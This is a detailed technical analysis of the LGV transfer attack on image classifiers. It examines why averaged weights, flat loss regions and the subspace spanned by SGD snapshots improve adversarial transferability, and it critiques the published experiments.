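The attack that cycles through the snapshots beats the averaged model on every target, so the averaged model does not capture the whole ensemble. The table gives the cycling attack's lead in percentage points and the share of LGV's total gain over the starting model that the averaged model achieves alone, both calculated from the success rates that Gubri and colleagues report.

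| Target | Lead, L∞ | Share of gain, L∞ | Lead, L2 | Share of gain, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.5 | 79% | 10.5 | 75% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.6 | 61% | 22.1 | 58% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 21.6 | 61% | 21.7 | 57% |
| WideResNet-50 | 21.0 | 58% | 22.1 | 53% |
| DenseNet-201 | 25.1 | 52% | 31.2 | 45% |
| VGG19 | 25.4 | 50% | 31.0 | 46% |
| Inception v1 | 26.6 | 44% | 37.0 | 36% |
| Inception v3 | 13.1 | 35% | 27.0 | 23% |

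The averaged model achieves most of LGV's success against another ResNet-50 but only about a third or less against Inception v3. The less a target resembles the surrogate, the more the attacker loses by replacing the snapshots with their mean. The share is high on ResNet-50 partly because LGV's success rate there is already above 95% and has little room to rise, but the trend continues among targets where LGV is far from 100%.

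The comparison mixes two changes, because the cycling attack uses one snapshot per step while the derivation concerns the mean of all forty gradients. Only the full-ensemble attack would separate their effects, and the original experiments don't include it. Li and colleagues' results with a ResNet-18 suggest that it would do at least as well as cycling on a ResNet-50. If so, the terms that the approximation omits account for the whole lead, and the averaged model is a much cruder substitute than the derivation implies.

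Gubri and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. The averaged model has less noise than a snapshot, but it is still one fixed network that the attack can overfit, while the cycling attack uses a different snapshot at every step. A change to the image that exploits one snapshot's peculiarities doesn't help against the next, so only changes that work on many snapshots accumulate.

A small control experiment in the LGV appendix supports this. Gubri and colleagues moved the starting model in one random direction and ran the whole attack on the result. In all ten directions they tried, transfer got steadily worse the further they moved the model. Random noise redrawn at every step, however, improves transfer. Changing the displacement can therefore make it helpful even if it would harm the surrogate when fixed, and the same appears to be true of LGV's snapshots.

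Classification accuracy is a bad way to choose between the two attacks. The averaged model is more accurate than the forty snapshots together, but adversarial images made with it transfer worse. Averaging the weights removes the snapshots' deviations, which cause errors in classification but also keep an adversarial image from fitting any single network too closely.

### Between the averaged model and the starting model

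The averaged model isn't always the best single network to attack, even within the small part of weight space that LGV explores. Gubri and colleagues tested networks on the straight line through the averaged model and the starting model:

w(c) = c·w₀ + (1 − c)·w̄

The line passes through the averaged model at c = 0 and the starting model at c = 1. They attacked networks along this line one at a time and measured how much the resulting images raised each target's loss. For the four targets in the ResNet family, the best surrogate had c between 0.154 and 0.538, depending on the target. They give no range for the other four targets.

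The noise argument doesn't predict this, because if w̄ were the centre of the good region, moving away from it in any direction should make results worse. But the snapshots don't surround the centre evenly in flat directions, because they start at w₀ and drift away, and ten epochs may be too short for them to drift back. Their mean is then too far from w₀, and adding some of w₀ back would bring it closer to the centre. A mix with c = 0.154 equals the average of the forty snapshots and about seven copies of w₀, and c = 0.538 corresponds to about 47 copies.

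The loss on ordinary images is consistent with this explanation, since the best surrogates lie in or just beyond the flat first half of the line. Past the starting model, the loss rises steeply at a c of about 1.2. The starting model is therefore close to a steep rise in loss, while the averaged model is not close to one on either side.

Another possible, simpler explanation is that the starting model is the better classifier, so mixing some of it in may restore features that the high learning rate damaged, with no downside as long as the mixture stays on the flat stretch. Measuring the accuracy of the mixtures would help distinguish the two explanations.

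The mixture is attractive to an attacker who can hold only one network in memory, because it needs no further training, just one more update of the batch-normalisation statistics. A value of c around 0.3 is within the range that suited the ResNet targets. It is unclear how much this would raise the success rate, since Gubri and colleagues report the targets' losses along this line, not success rates. An attacker with enough memory for the snapshots has less reason to use the mixture, because an image optimised against a single network could still overfit to it, even if that network is a better one.

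## Flat regions and the mismatch between surrogate and target

Gubri and colleagues explain LGV's success with what they call the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the target's loss, as a function of the image, looks like the surrogate's loss shifted in image space. The attack searches for an image at a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the peak is broad, the target's loss at that image is still high despite the shift, but if the peak is narrow, the target's loss there can be low.

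The idea comes from research on why some networks classify new images better than others. According to that research, the test loss resembles the training loss shifted in weight space, so a network in a wide minimum has a low loss on both. Gubri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pixels instead of weights and to maxima instead of minima. They consider the assumption of a shift particularly reasonable when surrogate and target share an architecture or belong to the same family. It is weaker for targets such as Inception v3.

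### Two peaks and a shift

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two well-separated peaks along one direction of the input. At a distance d from the top, the loss is 10·exp(−2d²) on the narrow peak and 7·exp(−d²/8) on the broad one. The target has the same two peaks, moved sideways by a fixed amount. If the attacker places the image exactly on top of one of the surrogate's peaks, the target's loss is:

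| Shift | Image on the narrow peak | Image on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 4.2 |

An attacker who sees only the surrogate would prefer the narrow peak because its loss is higher. With a shift of 1, the target would then give the correct class a probability of about 26%, which is often enough to make it the top prediction among a thousand classes. On the broad peak, the probability would be 0.2%.

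Which peak is better also depends on their heights and the size of the shift. With a shift below about 0.44, the narrow peak is better. With a shift of 1, the broad peak is better at its height of 7, but it would lose its advantage if its height were below about 1.5. Gubri and colleagues also point out that some kinds of flatness can't help, since a loss with no slope anywhere gives the attack no gradient to follow.

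### How flat the weights are

Because the hypothesis is about images and LGV changes the weights, Gubri and colleagues argue first that LGV finds flatter regions of weight space, and then that flatter weights produce broader peaks in the space of images.

For the first step, they computed the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian on 10,000 training images. They also drew ten random directions in weight space, moved each network up to a distance of 100 along them, and recorded how much its loss on ordinary images rose. The last column of this table gives the rise predicted from the trace alone.

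| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Loss increase at distance 100 | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 558 ± 57 | 16,258 ± 725 | 6.67 | 3.18 |
| Single snapshot | 168 ± 127 | 4,295 ± 517 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| Averaged model | 30 ± 1 | 1,837 ± 70 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The prediction uses the rule that random noise of variance σ² raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace. A random step of length 100 through 25.6 million dimensions changes each weight by about 0.02 on average. For the averaged model, the prediction is close to the measured value, so the trace and the random directions count as one piece of evidence. For the starting model, the loss rises twice as much as predicted, so the region gets steeper further out than the trace predicts. The starting model's loss rises by 6.67 at that distance, to about the level of uniform guessing or above, so the model has lost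 everything it learned. The averaged model's loss is only about 1.5 at the same distance.

The tuning of random noise for attacks is consistent with this. Gubri and colleagues report in their appendix that the best standard deviation was 0.005 around the starting model and 0.01 around the averaged model, so the averaged model's weights can move twice as far before it becomes a worse surrogate.

One objection is that these measures depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without changing what the network does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function and therefore the same adversarial examples, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

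Batch normalisation creates the same problem in a ResNet. Doubling the weights in front of a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. Part of the difference in curvature between the starting model and the snapshots could therefore come from the size of their weights. To explain the whole drop from 558 to 168, LGV's ten epochs would have to make the weights about 80% larger, which anyone could check in the published models.

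However, the scale of the weights can't explain why the averaged model is flatter than the snapshots. The norm of the averaged weights is never larger than the average norm of the snapshots' weights, and smaller weights make a network look sharper. Yet the averaged model's largest eigenvalue is less than a fifth of a typical snapshot's.

### From weights to pixels

Flat weights could lead to broad peaks because changing a pixel can have the same effect as changing a weight. If the first layer multiplies a pixel value of 100 by a weight of 0.5, raising the pixel by 4 adds 2 to the product, and so does raising the weight by 0.02. A network that tolerates small changes to its first-layer weights should therefore tolerate some small changes to the image.

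This argument is limited because a ResNet's first layer applies the same weights all over the image, so most pixel changes can't be reproduced exactly by changing the weights. Also, the Hessian measures flatness on ordinary images, where the loss is low, but the hypothesis requires flatness around adversarial images, where the loss is high.

Gubri and colleagues therefore looked directly at the loss around the images. For a test image x, they crafted one adversarial example on LGV and another on the starting model, and examined the plane through these three points. The first axis runs from x to the LGV example. The second is the direction from x to the other example, minus its component along the first axis. For example, if both changes have length 3, the maximum the L2 attack allows, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the LGV example is at (3, 0) and the other at (0.9, 2.86).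 They used the L2 attack because the images it allows form a disk around x in this plane.

They did this for 500 test images and averaged the losses over the 500 disks. The starting model's loss has very sharp maxima, while LGV's loss is much smoother and its adversarial examples lie in a wide region of high loss. The starting model's maxima also attract gradient ascent much more strongly, and they think this is why the starting model's adversarial examples overfit.

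Both kinds of averaging in this experiment could affect the pictures. LGV's loss is an average over forty networks, which would look smoother than a single network's loss even if each snapshot were as sharp as the starting model. But Gubri and colleagues also compared single networks and found that a snapshot gives flatter adversarial examples than the starting model, and the averaged model gives flatter ones still. Averaging over the 500 disks probably blurs the starting model's peak, because the peak's position depends on an angle that differs from image to image, but the peak still looks sharp. The planes avoid the scaling problem because pixel values mean the same thing for every network.

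The evidence for the shift is that the targets' loss contours in the same planes have the same general shape as LGV's but are offset from them. LGV's loss lines up particularly well with the ResNet-50 target's, and Gubri and colleagues report an offset for the other targets too.

This visual comparison covers two dimensions, while a standard ImageNet input has 150,528, so a shift in a random direction would lie almost entirely outside the plane. A target that responded less strongly to the same changes would also have its contours further from x, but its loss would be stretched rather than shifted. This difference matters for the hypothesis, though it may not matter much for the attacker, because a broad peak tolerates both. A more direct test would find the displacement that best aligns the two losses for each image, then check whether attacks tend to fail when that displacement exceeds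 the peak's width.

### Why a high learning rate leads to flat regions

A high learning rate leads to flatter regions because the weights can't settle where the loss curves too sharply for the step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) studied this in full-batch gradient descent, where every update uses the whole training set. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian generally rose until it reached 2/η, the stability limit for plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The weights then swung back and forth along the direction of sharpest curvature, further each time, until the loss spiked. But the eigenvalue stayed at or just above this limit, and the loss kept falling over the long run.

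In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained at a rate of 2/200, which held the eigenvalue near 200. When they cut the rate to 2/300, the eigenvalue immediately started rising and stopped only at the new limit of 300. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that the eigenvalue never reached the limit, it climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training therefore tends to move towards sharper regions unless the learning rate prevents it, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know why. Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) and explained mathematically why its sharpness ends up just below the limit.

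With momentum γ, the limit becomes (2 + 2γ)/η. For γ = 0.9, the ResNet-50's training schedule gives these limits:

| Phase | Learning rate | Limit on the largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training, epochs 1–30 | 0.1 | 38 |
| Epochs 31–60 | 0.01 | 380 |
| Epochs 61–90 | 0.001 | 3,800 |
| Epochs 91–120 | 0.0001 | 38,000 |
| Epochs 121–130 | 0.00001 | 380,000 |
| LGV | 0.05 | 76 |

By this rule, the network could settle at its final eigenvalue of 558 only after epoch 60. That eigenvalue is more than seven times the limit at LGV's learning rate. Cohen and colleagues cite Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020), who studied networks that were already above the limit when training began. Some became unstable at first and then moved to a region flat enough for the step size. LGV looks similar because its loss jumps at the start and then partly recovers, although it starts from a trained network.

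The figure of 76 doesn't hold for LGV, whose snapshots have an average eigenvalue of 168, more than twice as high. Cohen and colleagues derived the formula only for full-batch training, and they report that under SGD the eigenvalue doesn't always settle at a fixed value. LGV trains on small batches, but these usually lower the eigenvalue, so one would expect the snapshots' eigenvalues to be below 76.

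One possible explanation is that the weights were still moving when the snapshots were taken. The limit applies where the weights can settle, but at a snapshot they may be partway up the side of a valley, where the curvature could be higher. The averaged model should be closer to the bottom, and its eigenvalue of 30 is below the limit. The Hessian may also have been measured on a slightly different loss from the one SGD minimises, for example if the measurement uses stored normalisation statistics instead of each batch's own. The snapshots also vary so much (168 ± 127) that some are probably below 76.

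There is better evidence that a higher learning rate reduces sharpness under SGD, although nobody can predict the exact sharpness. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies that found this. In one, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2019) removed the part of each SGD update along the steepest direction, and the largest eigenvalue rose more than usual, which suggests that movement in that direction helps keep sharpness down. These findings don't show that flat networks are better surrogates, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that sharpness affects generalisation.

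### Flat snapshots that transfer badly

Flatness alone doesn't make a good surrogate, since single snapshots are flatter than the starting model but their adversarial examples usually transfer worse. In the input planes, the starting model has the sharpest adversarial examples, followed by a snapshot, the averaged model and LGV. Except for the snapshot, success rates rise in the same order.

Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must be involved. They argue that, to benefit from the flat region, the attack must use the whole set of snapshots rather than a single flat one. In their view, this makes an image that maximises the surrogate's loss more likely to come close to maximising the target's.

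Their reply explains why LGV beats its individual snapshots, but not why the averaged model, which is also a single network, does too. The two-peak example suggests that a snapshot may have a broad peak but a larger shift than the averaged model, because SGD leaves noise in its weights that averaging mostly removes. However, the LGV experiments measure flatness but not the size of the shift. Without that measurement, one can fit the hypothesis to almost any result by assuming a larger or smaller shift.

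Flat weights don't seem to be necessary for better transfer either, since random noise redrawn at every step improves transfer even from the sharp starting model. In the appendix, Gubri and colleagues report that this noise also makes the adversarial examples slightly flatter. This is to be expected, because an image with a high loss on many slightly different networks is likely to be on a broad peak. The broad peaks may therefore result partly from attacking varied networks, whether or not each network is flat.

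The evidence from LGV that flatness improves transfer is mostly correlational, because raising the learning rate also changes the network's accuracy, its position in weight space and the variety among its snapshots. Training that directly penalises sharpness also improves transfer and is closer to a controlled experiment, but it may change other properties of the network. *Going Further* recommends studying these secondary effects and notes that researchers disagree about whether sharpness matters for ordinary classification.

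### Misleading flatness in later attacks

Other researchers have tried to find broad peaks by changing the attack instead of the surrogate, so that it favours adversarial images whose neighbours also have a high loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports that this improves transfer in experiments, but notes that little theory explains why.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) measured the relationship between flatness and transfer for images crafted on Inception-v3. Transfer had a rank correlation of −1 with the standard deviation of the loss around the image and −0.87 with the slope of the loss. A rank correlation of −1 means that the flatter examples transferred better without exception. This doesn't show that flatness caused the better transfer, since an attack that avoids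 overfitting for some other reason could also produce examples on broader peaks of the loss.

Theoretical work has since questioned how much flatness alone improves transferability. Fan, Li and colleagues derived a bound on transferability in *Transferability Bound Theory* and concluded that it challenges the common belief that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound that depends on both flatness and the discrepancy between surrogate and target. This agrees with the two-peak example, where the benefit of a broad peak depends on the size of the shift. The paper's attack therefore looks for flat regions on several diverse surrogates.

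Searching for flat regions can also lead an attack to maxima where the loss is too low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie et al., 2025) compares the loss surfaces that different attacks reach. An attack that penalises large gradients reached flatter regions than one that averages gradients from random nearby points, but the maximum loss there was lower. Niu and colleagues attribute the lower maximum to the random sampling, which makes the direction of ascent unstable. Their attack moves each sample in the direction of the previous gradient, and they report that it reaches flat regions with high loss.

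An attack's measure of flatness can also be misleading. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures within a radius ξ of the adversarial image. The first is the largest drop in loss, and the second is ξ times the length of the largest gradient.

The first measure can make even a narrow peak look flat if the radius is too small. The loss on the narrow peak in the example above drops by only 0.05 within a radius of 0.05, but by 8.6 within a radius of 1. The second measure can fail on a small plateau with steep drops around it, because the gradients on the plateau are tiny. Zhang and colleagues call this "deceptive flatness". Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the two measures, and they report that it transfers better than six earlier attacks.

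They suggest that such plateaus typically come from unstable training of the surrogate. This may be a concern for LGV, whose high learning rate makes training unstable at first. The Hessian wouldn't reveal a steep drop some distance away, because it measures curvature only at a single point. The random directions and the input planes test a wider area, but they could still miss a drop in an untested direction. The cycling attack gives some protection in practice, because it changes snapshots at every step.

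## The subspace spanned by the snapshots

The snapshots are flatter than the starting model, but each is a poor surrogate on its own. Gubri and colleagues therefore also studied how the snapshots differ from their average, and whether these differences point in special directions of weight space.

Write dₖ = wₖ − w̄ for the difference between snapshot k and the averaged model. The deviation subspace contains every setting of the weights that has the form

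w = w̄ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀d₄₀

where the coefficients z₁ to z₄₀ can be any numbers. With z₇ = 1 and the rest at zero, w is snapshot 7. With all of them at zero, it is the averaged model. The definition follows subspace inference, one of the Bayesian methods that inspired LGV.

A network with only three weights might have three snapshots at (7, 3, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (4, 0, 1). Their mean is (4, 2, 1), and their differences from it are (3, 1, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 0). Combinations of these differences can change the first two weights freely but never the third, so the subspace is a plane. The three differences span only two dimensions because they sum to zero, so the third is minus the sum of the other two.

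For the same reason, LGV's forty differences span at most 39 of the 25,557,032 dimensions of weight space (Gubri and colleagues count 40). Random noise therefore lies almost entirely outside this subspace. A random step of length 50 has a component of only about 0.06 inside it.

### Noise on the weights and noise on the gradient

The baseline for these experiments adds random-direction noise to the starting model's weights and redraws it at each attack step. Under L∞, this raised the attack success rate on the ResNet-50 target from 45.3% to 60.6%. Across all eight targets and both norms, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points, but only a narrow range of noise sizes helped.

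As a control, Gubri and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the gradient at the pixels rather than changing the weights. They tried standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², and none improved transfer. Gubri reports in his thesis that the best standard deviation gave a success rate of 46.4% on ResNet-50, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and did 0.6 points worse than no noise on ResNet-152. He also mentions that Wu and colleagues (2018) did improve transfer by adding noise to the image. Their attack averaged the gradients of several noisy images at each step, so the improvement may have come from the smoothing rather than the noise itself.

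The two kinds of noise are related, since changing the weights also changes the gradient at the pixels. With e for the noise on the weights, the linear approximation used earlier for the averaged model gives

g(w₀ + e) ≈ g(w₀) + J·e

where g is the gradient at the pixels and J its rate of change with the weights, as before. The noise has mean zero and covariance σ²I, which means that all weights have the same variance and no two are correlated. The change in the gradient, J·e, then also has mean zero, and its covariance is

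E[ (J·e)(J·e)ᵀ ] = J · E[ e·eᵀ ] · Jᵀ = σ²·J·Jᵀ

Noise added directly to the gradient instead has covariance σ′²I, so it disturbs every pixel equally and independently. Noise on the weights disturbs some pixels more than others, and the disturbances are correlated across many pixels. To first order, the two attacks differ only in the covariance of the gradient noise.

A small network shows where the correlations come from. Suppose it scores an image x as v₁(a·x) + v₂(b·x), where a and b are two patterns. The gradient with respect to the pixels is v₁a + v₂b. Noise on v₁ and v₂ changes how much of each pattern the gradient contains, but the gradient is still a mixture of the two. Noise added directly to an image of 150,528 pixel values lies almost entirely in directions orthogonal to both patterns.

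Gubri and colleagues call the result "structured" noise and credit it with the better transfer. The derivation shows how the two kinds of noise differ, but not why the structured kind helps. Perhaps it helps the attack find pixels whose gradients don't depend on the exact weights. Suppose two pixels both have a gradient of 1, and noise on the weights changes the first by a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second by 2. The first pixel's gradient keeps its sign in about 98% of the steps and the second's in only 69%, so the first pixel moves more consistently. With direct noise of standard deviation 1, both gradients would keep their sign in 84% of the steps, and the attack would treat the pixels alike.

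This can't be the whole explanation, because the L2 attack doesn't take signs, yet it gains even more from noise on the weights (20.5 points on ResNet-50, against 15.3 under L∞). The linear approximation may also be too simple. It assumes the gradient changes linearly with the weights, so the disturbances average to zero and the mean gradient of many noisy copies equals the starting model's gradient. In a real network, the mean gradient also depends on how the gradient curves as the weights change, which may explain part of the gain.

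The same derivation applies to LGV with a different covariance. If the weights vary around the averaged model with covariance C, the gradient varies with covariance J·C·Jᵀ. Random-direction noise has the same variance in all 25.6 million directions, while the snapshots vary in at most 39. The next four tests check whether those 39 directions are better than random ones.

### Random noise around the averaged model

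LGV could beat noise around the starting model only because its snapshots are centred on a better model. To rule this out, Gubri and colleagues added noise in random directions to the averaged model. If only the centre and some variety among the models mattered, these noisy copies would do as well as the snapshots.

The attack used fifty noisy copies of the averaged model, one for each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which worked best for that model. The noise raised the averaged model's success rate by 1.3 to 10.2 points, with an average of 6.9 over the eight targets and both norms. LGV still beat the noisy copies on every target under both norms, by 4.3 to 29.2 points, with an average of 16.1. The smallest gap was on ResNet-50 and the largest on Inception v1, both under L2.

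So the directions of the deviations matter, and variety around a good centre is not enough. The comparison was fair in two respects: Gubri and colleagues tuned the size of the noise for transfer, and fifty noisy copies span about as many dimensions as the snapshots do, so each attack used a tiny part of weight space.

The snapshots are probably worse classifiers than the noisy copies, but they make a much better set of surrogates. By the trace rule, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the averaged model's loss by about 0.09. Averaging the forty snapshots' predictions gives a test loss of 1.310, compared with 1.128 for the averaged model. Averaging predictions can't raise the loss above the members' mean loss, so the snapshots' mean loss must be at least 0.18 higher than the averaged model's.

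Adding equal noise to all weights may do worse than SGD partly because the noise has to be small enough for the steepest directions, while SGD moves further in the flat ones. A stricter baseline would use random noise that is larger in flat directions, which would separate the benefit of moving further from that of moving in particular directions.

In his thesis, Gubri suggests why SGD's directions might be special. He cites Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018), who found that SGD's updates concentrate in a tiny subspace of the weight space. He hypothesizes that LGV's subspace covers places where SGD is likely to go, and that a target trained with SGD is more likely to be in such a place than in a random one. This is hard to take literally, because an Inception network has no position in a ResNet-50's weight space, and even another ResNet-50 with a different random start usually ends up far away.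 A weaker but more plausible version is that SGD tends to change what a network computes in similar ways, whatever the network's position or architecture.

### Random draws inside the subspace

The forty snapshots could be special points, or any points from the same subspace could do as well. To find out, Gubri and colleagues replaced the snapshots with random ones. They drew each coefficient z₁ to z₄₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so every new network mixes the deviations of all forty snapshots. Gubri and colleagues report these success rates under L2, in per cent:

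| Target | Noise in all directions | Draws inside the subspace | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| WideResNet-50 | 75.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| VGG19 | 55.8 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Inception v1 | 42.7 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| Inception v3 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 43.1 |

The draws nearly match LGV. Averaged over both norms, they score 1.45 points lower than LGV and 14.7 points higher than random noise in all directions. Within the ResNet family they are practically level with LGV, and on ResNet-50 they do slightly better. They fall furthest behind LGV on the Inception networks, by 4.5 and 5.7 points under L2.

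Gubri and colleagues conclude that the subspace is "densely" related to transfer, meaning that good surrogates are found throughout it, not only at the points SGD visited. They mention a parallel in the space of images, where Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found a 44-dimensional space of adversarial changes to handwritten digits. Different models shared 25 of those dimensions.

The result is weaker evidence about individual directions than the word "densely" suggests. The random coefficients give the draws the same pattern of variation as the snapshots, so the draws vary mostly in the directions where the snapshots differed most, and barely in those where they hardly differed. The test therefore shows that the snapshots' centre and pattern of variation are enough for most of LGV's success, and that their exact positions matter only a little, mainly for distant targets.

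The size of the draws is uncertain, because the printed formula would put them much farther from the averaged model than the snapshots are. The formula multiplies each of the forty deviations by an independent coefficient of variance 1 and adds the results, so the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the forty squared lengths. A typical draw would then be √40 (about 6.3) times as far from the averaged model as a typical snapshot. Gubri's thesis repeats the formula without a scaling factor.

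If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the averaged model, its average increase is forty times as large for networks drawn from the subspace as for the snapshots. A snapshot's increase is at least 0.18, so the draws' would be at least 7.3. That would put their loss above the 6.9 of uniform guessing, and they should be useless. Yet their adversarial examples fool the ResNet-50 target more than 96% of the time. Either the loss rises much more slowly in the subspace, or the experiment included a scaling factor missing from the formula. Dividing by √40 would put the draws as far out as the snapshots on average, and the results look like those of networks at about that distance. Checking the published code for such a factor would be a useful first step in repeating the experiment.

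An attacker has little reason to use these draws at any scale, because doing so requires already having the snapshots and recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for every new network.

### Which directions matter

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Each later principal direction has the most variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Gubri and colleagues used PCA to examine whether the directions in which the snapshots vary most also help transfer most.

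In the example with three weights, the snapshots' differences from the mean are 3, −3 and 0 along the first weight, and 1, 1 and −2 along the second. The squares add up to 18 and 6, so the first principal direction has 75% of the variance and the second has 25%. (Here the principal directions happen to follow single weights. In a ResNet-50 each one mixes millions.) Projecting the snapshots onto the first direction keeps their variation along it and sets everything else to the mean:

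| Directions kept | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (7, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | 100% |
| 1 | (7, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | 75% |
| 0 | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | 0% |

With no directions left, all three snapshots have become the averaged model.

Gubri and colleagues computed the principal directions of LGV's forty snapshots, kept the first C, projected every snapshot onto them, and attacked the forty projected networks as usual. They raised C step by step to move from the averaged model to the full LGV surrogate, so they could compare the attack's success rate at each step with the share of variance those directions captured.

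Success rose almost in proportion to the variance kept for the ResNet-50 target, and roughly so for the other ResNet-like targets. Each direction added about the same amount of success for the two Inception networks, regardless of its variance. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 were in between.

To see how much the two patterns differ, suppose the first ten directions hold 60% of the variance. On ResNet-50 under L2, where the averaged model succeeds 85.8% of the time and LGV 96.3%, these ten would provide 60% of the gain and raise success to about 92%. On Inception v3, where the corresponding rates are 15.8% and 42.8%, they would provide only 10/39 of the gain and raise success to about 23%. Someone who kept only ten directions to save memory would lose little on ResNet-50 but would lose most of LGV's advantage over the averaged model on Inception v3.

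Gubri and colleagues take this to mean that the variance of the weights distinguishes directions that are more useful for transfer from less useful ones when the surrogate and target are similar, but not when they are dissimilar. They add that these directions are better than random ones even for the Inception targets.

The nearly straight line for ResNet-50 might also arise because removing a direction brings the snapshots closer to their average. In the example, the third snapshot lands exactly on the average when only one direction remains. The share of variance kept equals the share kept of the snapshots' mean squared distance from the average, so success might depend on this distance and not on which directions remain. One could test this by keeping all the directions and shrinking every deviation from the average by the same factor. Multiplying the deviations by 0.87, for instance,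 leaves about 75% of the variance. If the shrunken snapshots did as well as projected ones with 75% of the variance, the ranking of directions would not help explain the results on the ResNet targets.

This objection is weaker for the Inception targets, where directions with very little variance raise success about as much as directions with a lot. Distance alone would not produce this, so the low-variance directions must contribute in some other way.

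PCA also has the same scaling problem as the Hessian, so a direction can rank high in variance and still have little effect on what the network computes.

### Deviations from another model

The last test asks whether the useful directions belong to one particular network. Gubri and colleagues trained LGV snapshots from a second ResNet-50, which had the same training settings as the first but a different random start. They took the differences between these new snapshots and their own average, and added them to the first network's averaged model:

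w̄ + (w′ₖ − w̄′), for k = 1 to 40

The prime marks the second network. If the deviations suited only the network they came from, they would do no better here than random noise.

They did better by 3.3 to 12.3 points, with an average of 8.6 over the eight targets and both norms, but worse than the averaged model's own deviations by 1.0 to 16.8 points, with an average of 7.5. The next table gives their success rates under L2 and the share of LGV's lead over random noise that remains after the transplant, calculated from the published rates.

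| Target | Success with transplanted deviations | Share of the lead that survives |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 74% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.1% | 67% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 84.2% | 65% |
| WideResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60% |
| DenseNet-201 | 69.8% | 54% |
| VGG19 | 65.7% | 45% |
| Inception v1 | 55.0% | 42% |
| Inception v3 | 27.4% | 32% |

The share falls steadily as the target becomes less like the surrogate, so the surrogate's deviations help mostly against similar networks.

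It is surprising that a transplant works at all, because two independently trained ResNet-50s don't have the same features in the same channels. An edge detector in channel 7 of a layer in one network may be in channel 31 of that layer in the other, so a deviation that adjusts the detector in the first network adjusts something unrelated in the second.

Gubri and colleagues conclude that the subspace has generic properties that relate to transfer, but they don't identify these properties. The simplest candidate is how much the weights in each layer change. Random-direction noise treats all weights equally, while SGD probably changes some layers much more than others. This pattern would survive the transplant even if the individual channels don't match. Shuffling each layer's transplanted deviations among that layer's weights would test this. If the shuffled deviations worked as well as the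 intact ones, better-designed random noise could replace them.

Gubri and colleagues also describe the subspace as "optimal" for the network it came from, but the experiment shows only that it works better for that network than another network's subspace does.

They then tried the deviations on an ordinary, fully trained ResNet-50, again one that the deviations didn't come from:

w₀ + γ(w′ₖ − w̄′)

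The factor γ scales the deviations. On separate images, using ten deviations for each run, γ = 0.5 was best for all eight targets. With γ = 1, the success rate was 32.8 points lower on average, and almost 60 points lower for one combination of target and norm. Halved deviations beat random noise around the same model by 2.9 to 13.9 points, with an average of 10.0.

The best size for random noise was also half as large around the starting model as around the averaged model. Gubri and colleagues link both differences to the starting model being sharper. The Hessian traces only roughly match this factor of one half. The starting model's trace is almost nine times as large, so noise around it would have to be a third as large to raise the loss by the same amount. At the sizes that transfer best, the trace rule implies that noise raises the starting model's loss about twice as much as the averaged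 model's.

Together, these experiments allow a rough estimate of how much LGV owes to its place in weight space and how much to its directions. Averaging the published success rates over the eight targets gives:

| Surrogate | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Starting model with random noise | 31.4% | 42.8% |
| Starting model with another network's deviations, halved | 40.7% | 53.9% |
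| Averaged model alone | 50.3% | 54.0% |
| Averaged model with random noise | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Averaged model with another network's deviations | 64.6% | 70.8% |
| Averaged model with its own deviations (LGV) | 70.9% | 79.3% |

Under L2, replacing the starting model with the averaged model raises success by about 24.5 points, as does keeping the starting model and adding another network's deviations. Under L∞, replacing the model gains 27 points, while adding the deviations gains 18. Doing both raises success by less than the sum of the two gains. Only the averaged model was tested with its own deviations, so adding LGV's deviations to the starting model they came from would complete the comparison.

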